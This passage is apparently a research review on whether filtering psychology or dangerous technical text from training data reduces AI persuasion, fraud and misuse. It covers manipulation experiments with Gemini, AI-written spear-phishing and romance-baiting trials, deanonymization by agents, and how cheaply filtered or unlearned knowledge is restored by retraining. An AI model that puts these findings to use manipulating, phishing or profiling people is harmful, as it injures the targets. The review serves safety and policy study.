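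Participants also rated their partner on seven things that might encourage giving, and the AI scored higher than the canvassers on all of them. The biggest difference was in helping people plan when and how they would act, followed by leading them from a small commitment to a larger one. Psychologists have long studied both techniques, and nothing in the AI's basic strategy called for them. This is some of the best evidence that chatbots use knowledge of psychology, but it is weak, because the ratings describe what people felt their partner had done, and someone who has just been persuaded may give high marks for everything.

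### Instructing a model to manipulate

In Google DeepMind's study, Akbulut and colleagues tested manipulative tactics directly, running nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Two groups talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden purpose in both cases. The researchers told it to use manipulative tactics with the first group and not to deceive the second. A control group read a set of cards that favoured one side.

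In the finance experiments, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a small real bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, they chose between two made-up food supplements. The researchers recorded whether people became more certain of their view, changed sides, agreed to a further step such as signing a petition, or gave up some of their bonus.

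The results varied a lot by subject:

- In finance, the AI beat the cards on three of the four measures, including the one that involved real money.
- In public policy it also beat the cards on three measures, but not on donations.
- In health it had no significant effect on what people did. When it had a hidden purpose but no instruction to manipulate, it was actually worse than the cards at strengthening people's views.

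The weak result in health may be poor evidence that people resist manipulation on that subject. The health cards took the form of user reviews, which may have been unusually convincing, and participants found the chatbot repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suggest Gemini's safety training on health may have made it stick closely to its instructions.

Results also varied by country, with participants in India differing significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In health and public policy, participants in India were more likely to take the further step or give up money, but fewer of them became more certain of their views. These comparisons pool the experimental conditions, so some of the differences may reflect how readily people in each country sign a petition or spend a bonus, regardless of who asks them.

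In the policy conversations, instructing the AI to manipulate people raised the share of its replies that contained at least one manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%. But the two versions were equally successful on all the policy measures and on most of the others. The manipulative version did strengthen more people's views in finance and change more people's minds in health.

Appeals to guilt and fear may even have been counterproductive, since they were associated with less success, while attacking outsiders and making people doubt their surroundings were associated with more. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when a conversation was already going badly. The researchers also looked for only eight tactics. These did not include framing, loss aversion or anchoring, which Skladany would ban from training data, so the count would have missed any use of them.

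### Why studies of personalization disagree

Personalization added 0.43 points in the *Levers* experiments, which is small next to the average effect of 8.5 points without it. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods: putting the participant's initial rating and written reasons in the prompt, training models on data that also included details such as age and party, and giving all of this information to a reward model. No method added more than one point in any experiment.

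Two smaller studies seem to contradict this. Sandra Matz and others, cited by Akbulut and colleagues, found that messages an AI system had tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. Francesco Salvi and others had GPT-4 debate people online, and it clearly outperformed human opponents when it had personal details about them.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. The clearest result in Salvi's study compares GPT-4, given personal details, with human debaters, so it doesn't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the details. Matz's team compared tailored with untailored messages, but tested only single messages. In a conversation, even a model given no information about someone can adapt to what they say, which leaves less for a profile to add. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect,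 because only large estimates reach statistical significance.

Personalization can help only if different messages work best on different people. If τᵢ(m) is the effect of message m on person i, the most that personalization can gain is

G = E[maxₘ τᵢ(m)] − maxₘ E[τᵢ(m)]

where E is the average over people. The first term gives each person the message that works best on them, and the second gives everyone the message that works best on average.

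Matching arguments to individuals can have only a small effect when people respond fairly similarly and their profiles are a poor guide to what will work on them. As an invented example, suppose half of a group moves 10 points after an argument about jobs and 8 after one about crime, while the other half does the reverse. Using either argument on everyone moves the group by 9 points on average. A persuader who always picks the better argument for each person gets 10, a gain of one point. If the persuader picks correctly only 70% of the time, the average is 9.4 and the gain falls to 0.4.

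The profiles in the *Levers* study contained little detail. Park and colleagues found that demographic details barely help a model predict what an individual will say, while a two-hour interview helps a lot. Someone with years of a person's private messages might gain much more than 0.43 points, but none of these experiments tested that. Those messages would be in the prompt, though, and restrictions on training data don't cover prompts.

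### What this implies for a ban on psychology texts

In short political conversations, knowledge of behavioural science does not seem to be the main reason AI is persuasive. Telling a model to use facts about the issue, such as railways or the minimum wage, was among the most effective changes researchers tested, and telling it to use psychological techniques often did worse. Models learn those facts from news and government reports, which a ban on psychology texts would not remove.

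Knowledge of people still matters, because a persuader has to decide which facts to mention. The reward model increased the persuasive effect of the open-weight models by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. The true share could be higher, because an extra claim may have more effect when a model makes few of them. Even so, most of the gain probably came from picking better replies, which takes some knowledge of what persuades people.

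The reward model gained much of that knowledge from records of conversations and their effects. These records are also human-generated data, and the UK's AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, already withholds most of the transcripts. Hackenburg and colleagues explain that the transcripts often contain personal data, and that others could use transcripts labelled with their effects to train persuasive models. If restricting data would make chatbots less persuasive, these experiments suggest that it would be better to restrict such records than textbooks.

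These experiments show which uses of a model's knowledge make it more persuasive, but not how persuasive it would be if it had never had that knowledge. Nobody appears to have tested how well a model trained without psychology texts persuades people.

The experiments also differ greatly from most misuse. Participants were paid adults who had agreed to take part, and they usually gave a stranger about ten minutes of attention. Outside a study, many people would stop reading. King cautions that DeepMind's laboratory results don't necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere. Ethical rules kept the stakes low, so nobody could lose their savings, and no experiment let a model spend weeks gaining someone's trust. A caller who claims that a grandson is in jail gives the victim few facts to check and no time to check them. Psychology may matter much more in such a call than in a debate about the minimum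 wage, and only trials that resemble fraud can show whether a model's knowledge of it adds anything.

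## Fraud, profiling and exploitation: what the model's knowledge adds

A few trials do resemble fraud. Most of them concern phishing, in which messages trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. An AI system could help by supplying general knowledge of how people react, gathering information about the target, or writing fluent messages cheaply. A ban on psychology texts would affect only the general knowledge, so whether it would help depends on which of these the AI contributed.

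### Phishing emails written by AI

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, recruited 101 people around universities who expected marketing emails, and recorded who clicked a link. Among recipients of ordinary spam, 12% clicked, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails by AI alone, and 56% for AI emails that people could correct. With only about 25 people in each group, the true rate for AI alone could be from roughly 35% to 70%, so the trial is weak evidence that AI equals the experts.

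The groups' emails differed in personalization as well as in who wrote them. The AI system searched the web for information about each recipient's work and colleagues, while the experts wrote one email for their whole group. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), reports that about 40% of the answers from people who got AI emails mentioned personal details as a reason for trust, compared with about 20% for the experts' email.

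The researchers also included well-known principles of influence, such as authority and scarcity, in the prompt, so the trial can't show what the model had learned about people in training.

The largest trial, reported in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), separates these contributions better. The researchers sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Open-weight models running on the researchers' own hardware summarized web search results about each person and wrote a personalized email. About 10.0% of those who received a personalized email clicked, compared with 3.7% for a generic AI email and 4.1% for a generic one written by a human.

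Czybik and colleagues describe this as nearly tripling the click rate, but the comparison isn't like for like. Everyone who got a personal email had information about them online, while most people who got a generic email had none. Comparing people with similar amounts of public information gives a smaller difference:

| Public information about the recipient | Personal AI email | Generic AI email | Generic human email |
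|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| A medium amount | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| A lot | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| None | not sent | 3.2% | 4.0% |

Personal details seem to have raised clicks by about two-thirds over the generic AI email for people in the first two rows, and hardly at all for people with a lot of information online. The figures are rough because the researchers sent each generic email to only about 100 people in each of the first three rows. They found that models with more material paraphrased more and strayed from the facts about the person. People with large public profiles may also be more careful.

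A researcher experienced in phishing also wrote personal emails to 100 employees, using the same information as the models, and 24 of the 99 people who received one clicked. The true rate could plausibly be as low as 17%, but that is still well above 10%. This is some of the best evidence that understanding people matters in fraud, because the human was much better than the models at turning the same facts into something a university employee would believe. However, the comparison involves a single human author and fairly small models, and knowing how universities work may have helped as much as knowing psychology.

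The models were much cheaper, however, at about three cents per email. The researcher spent seven minutes on each one, which would cost $1.40 at $12 an hour. Dividing these costs by the click rates gives about $5.80 per click for the human and $0.30 for the AI, so a fraudster with thousands of targets might well choose the AI despite its worse emails. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable.

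*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) came closer to varying the psychology. It compared emails by GPT-4 with emails that people wrote using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a message seem credible and relevant. According to Czybik and colleagues, in a trial with 112 people, up to 44% of recipients clicked on GPT-4's emails and up to 79% on the human ones. The rules may well have helped, but we can't tell how much of the gap they explain, because the emails also differed in whether a person or GPT-4 wrote them.

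*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) varied only the information GPT-4o had about the target. The model wrote emails to 180 American workers, who knew that the emails were fake. Participants said they would open the link 31.9% of the time when the model had only the name of their workplace, and 43.0% of the time when it also had their name, job, duties, a coworker's name and a shared project. Wrong details made people suspicious, as when an email asked someone to bring lesson plans they never write. These are survey answers, so they may not predict what people do with real emails.

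In one experiment in *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (2024), about 10% of recipients at a university entered their login details, which is closer to harm than clicking a link. Whether an email drew on the organization's internal affairs made a significant difference.

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 of the volunteers (11%) clicked at least once. The study had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether AI makes older people more vulnerable. The volunteers knew they had joined a study about emails, which may have made them more cautious than usual.

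### A week of conversation

Fraud that takes weeks depends more on trust. In romance-baiting, a fraudster builds a friendship or love affair by text and then steers the victim towards a fake investment site. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) imitated the trust-building stage in a trial with 22 people. Each participant chatted for seven days with two partners, one human and one AI, believing both were human. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About 46% (roughly ten people) did so for the AI and 18% (roughly four) for the human. Participants also said they trusted the AI more.

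The human partners were probably less skilled than real fraudsters. They were university staff with six hours of training who took part as part of their job, whereas workers in scam compounds have months of practice and often face violence if they fail. The two partners also recommended different apps, and ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out.

Both kinds of partner followed plans based on fraudsters' playbooks, so the strategy didn't have to come from the model's training. The AI seems mainly to have been a more attentive companion. Participants sent it 70–80% of their messages, and one called it "a very good listener". This is partly a matter of cheap labour, since software can keep asking about someone's day for as long as they like. But the model also had to be able to write caring replies. Gressel and colleagues attribute this ability to post-training and to fiction, dialogue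 and supportive conversations, which Skladany's ban would not cover.

Safeguards that examine one message at a time have the same problem as filters on training data, because the material looks harmless. Gressel and colleagues tried three moderation tools, and none detected any of the romance-baiting conversations. Heiding and colleagues observe that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intention.

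### Profiling people from what they post

A fraudster who wants to personalize a message may first need to work out who the target is and how they live. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) gave language models the posts of real Reddit users and asked them to infer attributes such as location, income and sex. The first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and one of the top three guesses was right up to 95% of the time. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human investigators and worked 240 times as fast. Removing obvious identifying details from the text did not reliably prevent these inferences.

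Such inferences require general knowledge, but little of it is psychology. Someone who complains about delays on the Northern line probably lives in London, and a model could learn this from a newspaper or a transit map. Filtering out this kind of knowledge would remove much of what the model knows about ordinary life.

Models can also identify the person behind an anonymous account. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent a summary of each user's posts and access to web search. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67%) and named the wrong person for 25, at $1–4 per profile. In a separate test on partly redacted interviews with scientists,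 it appeared to identify nine of 33, though the researchers had to judge the matches by hand.

These figures probably overstate how easily an agent could identify people who are trying to hide, because users who publish a link to their LinkedIn profile have little reason to be careful about other clues. With a different method that compares large sets of profiles, Lermen and colleagues linked 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn, with 99% of the matches correct. When they split individual Reddit users' posts between film communities and tried to match the halves, the figure was only 2.8%.

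The share of correct names also depends on how many of the targets can be identified at all. Everyone in the Hacker News test had a public profile to find. Suppose that only one anonymous account in ten belonged to such a person, and that the agent still named a wrong person for 25 in every 338 accounts, or 7.4%. Then the chance that a name is correct would be

P(correct | named) = (0.1 × 0.67) / (0.1 × 0.67 + 0.074) ≈ 0.48

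or about half, compared with 90% in the test. That may not stop a stalker who can check each name, but it would give an automated fraud campaign many emails with the wrong details.

Lermen and colleagues think the danger is that a search that once took hours of expert work is now cheap enough to try on almost anyone. They don't claim that the models find clues a skilled investigator would miss.

### What criminals are known to do

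The most direct evidence of criminal use comes from Gressel and colleagues' interviews with 145 people who had worked in or around romance-baiting operations, mostly survivors of human trafficking. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish their writing, translate messages, and draft replies based on the conversation so far.

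The manipulation came mostly from prepared scripts, which workers copied, and from training in how to give victims "emotional value" and use personality types. Chatbots may have improved some replies, but the syndicates already had methods that worked.

Gressel and colleagues expect fraud operations to become fully automated, but they found none that already were. In one group of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did conversational work of the kind a chatbot could take over. Insiders told the researchers, however, that trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI, and that senior specialists handled the stage where victims hand over their money.

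Developers' own reports of misuse are another kind of evidence. Heiding and Lermen cite a 2025 report in which OpenAI says it disrupted more than forty malicious networks that used its models, and a similar report from Anthropic on its work against misuse. Developers can see what users ask for and how the model answers, but they usually can't see whether a victim paid, or whether the criminal would have done as well with a translation program and an old script. Any claim about how much the model contributed to the damage is therefore an inference.

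Official figures show the scale of online fraud but not how much AI adds to it. Heiding and Lermen cite FBI data in which Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, with more than 147,000 victims. They also cite data from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, in which reports of high-loss impersonation scams in this age group rose more than fourfold between 2020 and 2024. That period began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the totals include fraud committed without AI.

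### Sorting the contributions

The table shows what the AI systems supplied in the main cases.

| Case | General knowledge of people | Information about the target | Cheap labour and fluent language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues' phishing trial | Partly written into the prompt | Gathered from the web | Yes |
| Czybik and colleagues' phishing trial | Apparently weaker than the human author's | Gathered from the web | Yes, at three cents an email |
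| Romance-baiting trial | Attentive replies, with a strategy from the prompt | Came from the participant | Yes, for a week |
| Scam compounds | Mostly came from human scripts and training | Came from the victim | The main reported use |
| Linking anonymous accounts | Helped to interpret clues | The purpose of the task | Yes, at $1–4 a profile |

In these cases, there is clearer evidence that the AI contributes cheap labour and information about the target than that it contributes psychological expertise. This weakens the second premise as support for a ban on behavioural science. The premise is stronger when applied to knowledge of people in a broad sense, because someone has to judge which details will convince a reader and which reply will comfort a lonely person.

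No published trial appears to have compared two models on the same fraud when the models differ only in their knowledge of psychology. Both models would need the same information about the targets, and the trial would have to be large. If the unfiltered model got 10% of people to click a link and the filtered one got 8%, researchers would need about 3,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Trials with a hundred participants could detect only a very large effect.

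A simpler experiment would use one model and vary only whether the prompt contains psychological principles. If adding them made no difference, either the model already knew enough or the principles don't help much with phishing. This experiment would show whether a fraudster gains anything by adding the principles to the prompt, but it wouldn't replace a test on a filtered model.

### Limiting what a model can look up

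The personal details in Czybik and colleagues' emails came from a web search, which a filter on training data doesn't affect. Keeping such details from a model requires restricting access to them at the time of use. Websites could limit scraping (the automated copying of their pages), governments could restrict data brokers, which collect and sell personal details, and people and employers could publish less.

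Czybik and colleagues' trial suggests this could work, at least against personalized phishing. Their search found nothing usable for 3,731 of the 7,741 employees, so they could get only generic emails. But removing part of someone's information may achieve little. People with small public profiles clicked on personalized emails about as often as people with medium ones, which suggests a few accurate facts are enough. A university also can't easily hide the names and roles of its staff, and the researchers recommend only that organizations remove unnecessary details. They put at least as much weight on limiting the damage after someone clicks, for example by requiring a second proof of identity at login.

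Restrictions on access can also hinder fraudsters whom a developer can't control. The models in that trial ran on the researchers' own hardware, where no company could make them refuse, but the researchers still relied on Google to find information about their targets. Search companies could look for suspicious patterns, such as thousands of queries for email addresses at one organization. Companies that host AI agents could block requests to compile profiles of private individuals. Heiding and colleagues report that the models they used never refused such requests, though most refused to write an email openly described as phishing.

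These measures also have drawbacks. Journalists and people checking a landlord's record need to look others up too, and Lermen and colleagues point out that the posts that reveal so much about their writers are what make online communities valuable. The measures would also do little against romance-baiting, because the workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed got their victims' ages, jobs, family backgrounds and daily schedules by asking them.

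## Filtering dangerous technical knowledge out of training data

None of the studies of persuasion and fraud tested a model trained without part of the usual data. Researchers have built such models for technical subjects, mostly biology and medicine. Their experiments provide direct evidence about two of the five premises: that a model trained without certain data lacks the knowledge in it, and that restoring that knowledge takes substantial resources.

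### The biology filter in *Deep Ignorance*

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to train a model that knew ordinary biology but little that would help someone make a biological weapon. Most of them worked at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, or the UK's AI Security Institute. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, which a developer can't recall once people have downloaded them.

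Their filter had two stages. The first used a list of keywords, such as "pathogen", that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on worrying topics in biology. Documents containing fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, passed without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier (a model that sorts texts into categories) assessed the remaining documents in context, since an article on food poisoning can mention pathogens several times and be harmless. Experts had labelled many of its training examples. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 processors, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

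The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two listed terms. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage that used more specialised text. A weaker version used the classifier only in the final stage, which reduced the share removed there to about 5%. Both versions removed a lot of harmless text because O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to missing something dangerous.

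They then trained several models from scratch, one on all the data and the others on filtered data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. To make up for the text that filtering removed, they repeated a little of the remaining text.

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to avoid testing whether the models could really help make a weapon, so they used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so a model can beat chance without the relevant knowledge. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a second version that never showed the model the possible answers together, and checked which answer the model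 gave the highest probability.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model but still answered some questions correctly, whether from knowledge or by guessing. Their scores on other subjects, common sense and reading did not decline overall. So for this subject and model size, leaving out the documents removed most of the knowledge the test could detect.

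### Comparison with safeguards added after training

O'Brien and colleagues compared the filter with circuit breaking, one of the strongest safeguards that developers can add to a finished model. Circuit breaking trains the model so that text on the forbidden subject disrupts its internal processing. When the researchers simply asked the models questions, the two methods worked about equally well.

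Filtering and circuit breaking differed greatly in tamper resistance, which is how much further training it takes to give a model a capability that it lost or never had. Further training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This matters because companies often retrain open-weight models for harmless purposes. The filtered models resisted deliberate retraining on the filtered subject for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights) and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the safeguards added after training. This is probably because circuit breaking only suppresses knowledge that is still in the weights, whereas a filtered model has to learn it for the first time.

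In absolute terms, 300 million tokens isn't much. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run a few thousand more at little extra cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of undoing this filter at under $100.

That estimate assumes the attacker has the skill and already has suitable text, which may be much harder to get. The WMDP tests and document collections cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues think assembling a good collection on a subject like this could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need help from experts. Truly dangerous material would be harder still to collect. A filter therefore protects best when the text it removes is rare, because an attacker has to find that text to restore the knowledge.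 If a few standard textbooks would be enough, the attacker has to pay for little more than the computing.

O'Brien and colleagues also added false information about the subject to the training data, hoping to make the knowledge even harder to restore. This didn't clearly help, and it often raised the models' scores, perhaps because training on text that merely sounded like biology made them better at guessing.

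### When the information is in the prompt

The filter failed when the prompt supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, which experts should be able to answer from memory but other people would need the abstract to answer. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

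O'Brien and colleagues argue that this weakness matters less than it seems to, because someone who can search for a document can also read it without a model's help. This is persuasive for a single fact, but less so for a technical paper that a beginner can't follow. A model that explains the paper and answers questions about it may help far more than the search did, and filtering leaves most of that ability in place.

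A company that runs the model on its own servers can benefit from the weakness. It could connect the filtered model to a database on the sensitive subject for vetted users and withhold the database from everyone else. The developer of an open-weight model can't control access this way, because users decide what goes into the prompt.

The study has other limits, most of which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. Their models were weaker than other open models of the same size and were not trained as chatbots. They stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the original test, so even that model had only moderate knowledge. Scores on factual questions are also a poor measure of whether a model could guide someone through months of laboratory work. A better attack than those they tried might restore the knowledge sooner, so their figure for tamper resistance could be too high.

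### Anthropic's experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report a similar experiment at Anthropic, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models on equal amounts of data, with and without a filter, and tested them on WMDP questions. The filter reduced accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%.

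Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, because it counts only the part of the score above the 25% that guessing would give:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33

The calculation is sound, but it means the filtered model kept two-thirds of a small advantage over guessing. This is much weaker evidence than the near-chance results in *Deep Ignorance*. The filter caused no significant loss in general knowledge, code, mathematics or harmless chemistry and biology. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether further training would restore the knowledge.

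Chen and colleagues' most useful result may be that a developer has to train a model to find out whether a filter works, and can't judge the filter by how well it sorts test documents. They compared several classifiers on artificial documents, and the best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions. It was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they used it as a second step after a much smaller classifier. This two-step filter failed, since the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on everything. The smaller classifier worked on its own. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

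### Filtering single words and phrases

A filter that works on whole documents must either discard a long farming article because of two sentences about disease or keep those sentences. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted on English web pages.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Medicine was the forget domain, the subject the filter was meant to keep the model from learning. Everything else was the retain domain, and they paid particular attention to biology because it overlaps with medicine.

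The researchers identified medical tokens using a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into features people can recognise, such as one that responds to mentions of health. They used it to label a sample of documents, then trained a small classifier that needs little compute on those labels. The classifier looks at the words on both sides of each token, because "virus", for example, can be a medical or a computer security term.

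They then compared two ways to filter the medical tokens, masking and removal, and found that removal had the stronger effect. With masking, the model still reads a phrase such as "insert the catheter" when it predicts the words that follow, but training doesn't teach it to predict the phrase itself. Removal also replaces the phrase with a placeholder, so the model never reads it. Masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may still learn something about medical words from reading them.

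### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. For each filtered model, they estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. If C is the computation that went into the filtered model and C′ is the amount the unfiltered one would need, the slowdown is

S = C / C′

The largest model trained with medical tokens removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation (S ≈ 7,000). With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30 (S ≈ 30).

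Rathi and Radford increased the number of parameters and the amount of text together, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A 7,000-fold difference in computation therefore corresponds to about an 84-fold difference in parameters, which means that on medicine the 1.8-billion-parameter model was about as good as an unfiltered model with about 21 million. With document filtering, it was about as good as an unfiltered model with 330 million.

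The smallest model in the study had 61 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending a trend line beyond the models trained in the study. That makes the exact number uncertain, but token removal was clearly much more effective than document filtering. A large slowdown can also correspond to a modest difference in prediction, because predictions improve slowly as computation grows. As an invented example, suppose ten times more computation reduces a model's loss (its prediction error) by 11%. Then 7,000 times more would reduce it by only about 36%.

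The filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. On common health questions, the token-filtered models' written answers were at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's, while document filtering did less damage. One filtered model described bone cysts as a kind of bacteria. Token filtering slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering.

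Token removal was also more tamper-resistant than document filtering. Rathi and Radford compared both with RMU, an unlearning method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. At the largest model size, restoring medical knowledge took 13 times as much further training after token removal as after RMU. Document filtering was only 1.5 times as resistant as RMU, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found over circuit breaking.

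### Mistakes in the labels

Every filter makes mistakes. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small rise in errors made the filter much less effective.

A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by filtering more aggressively, which removes nearly all the medical text but also a lot of other text. Rathi and Radford found that large enough models could still learn the other subjects from what was left, although aggressive filtering made them somewhat worse at everything. Token classifiers also worked better with crude labels. They still worked fairly well when the researchers labelled only whole documents or sentences, and unlike document classifiers, they could outperform a weaker classifier whose labels they were trained on.

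Even a good classifier leaves more behind as the collection grows. If a collection has N documents, a fraction f of them are on the forbidden subject, and the filter catches a fraction r of those, then the number it misses is

M = N × f × (1 − r)

For example, suppose that one in a thousand of 500 million documents covers the subject, and that the filter catches 98% of those. It would miss 10,000 documents, or 200,000 in a collection 20 times as large. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence from a related problem, in which people deliberately plant bad documents in training data. The number of planted documents needed to influence a model stayed about the same as models grew. If documents that a filter misses work the same way, larger models need more accurate filters.

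### Whether a filtered model can still refuse

Some researchers worried that a model with no knowledge of a dangerous subject wouldn't recognise it well enough to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training chatbots to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing many more ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering learned the rule badly, refusing ordinary requests nearly as often as health questions.

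Rathi and Radford think that token removal makes the task easy because the model only has to detect words it has hardly been trained on. They cite as evidence that filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, both of which were missing from their training data. A developer could get such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it answer questions about strokes while refusing those about infections.

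This result applies to knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering doesn't work the same way for propensities such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harm, which don't depend on precise facts.

### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Another approach, called knowledge localization, is to train on the dangerous text but control where in the model the knowledge ends up. Shilov and colleagues reserved a small group of parameters for one subject. When the model trained on text labelled with that subject, only the reserved parameters could change. After training, they set those parameters to zero, which deleted most of what the model had learned from that text.

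Its main advantage is that it tolerates missing labels. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes that part too. Shilov and colleagues showed this by training a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removing its knowledge of Spanish. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label, so filtering would have left them all in the training data. After the deletion, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled total.

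They then removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Their method removed more of it than filtering did for any given level of general knowledge. But the method needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance, and the models were tiny by current standards.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once and to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, adds a separate module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of code. A developer can keep or delete each module, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model, which would take 16 training runs with filters.

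Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering and held up about as well under further training. When half of the data had no labels, GRAM removed more knowledge than filtering did. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar method that separates knowledge by source instead of subject. Its models matched ordinary ones on four general tests.

The method appeals to supporters of restriction mainly because it can preserve the knowledge for useful purposes. A company could give a vetted laboratory a version with virology knowledge and everyone else a version without it. If it released the weights, it would have to delete the module first. But the method is still experimental. Anthropic writes in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so. It also warns that some abilities may be too entangled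 with general knowledge for any method to separate.

### How quickly a filtered model catches up

Newer experiments make document filtering look less durable than *Deep Ignorance* did. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the medical test with models of up to about a billion parameters, removing the fifth of the training text with the most medical content. They then trained the filtered models further on medical papers. The largest model needed only about 100,000 tokens (roughly 75,000 words, the length of a novel) to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model.

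Glarou and Jaggi also added a second defence. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. This raised the further training needed 20-fold, to about 2.1 million tokens, with almost no loss in general prediction. The benefit grew with model size. Even so, 2.1 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text the model originally trained on.

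The table compares these figures with those of Shilov and colleagues. Each figure is the number of tokens on the forgotten subject needed to bring the model back to the level of an unfiltered one.

| Safeguard | Biology, 254 million parameters (Shilov and colleagues) | Medicine, about 1 billion parameters (Glarou and Jaggi) |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after pretraining (RMU) | 13 million | 0.15 million (added to document filtering) |
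| Document filtering | 85–92 million | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | not tested | 0.23 million |
| Knowledge confined, then deleted | 92 million | not tested |
| Document filtering plus suppression | not tested | 2.09 million |

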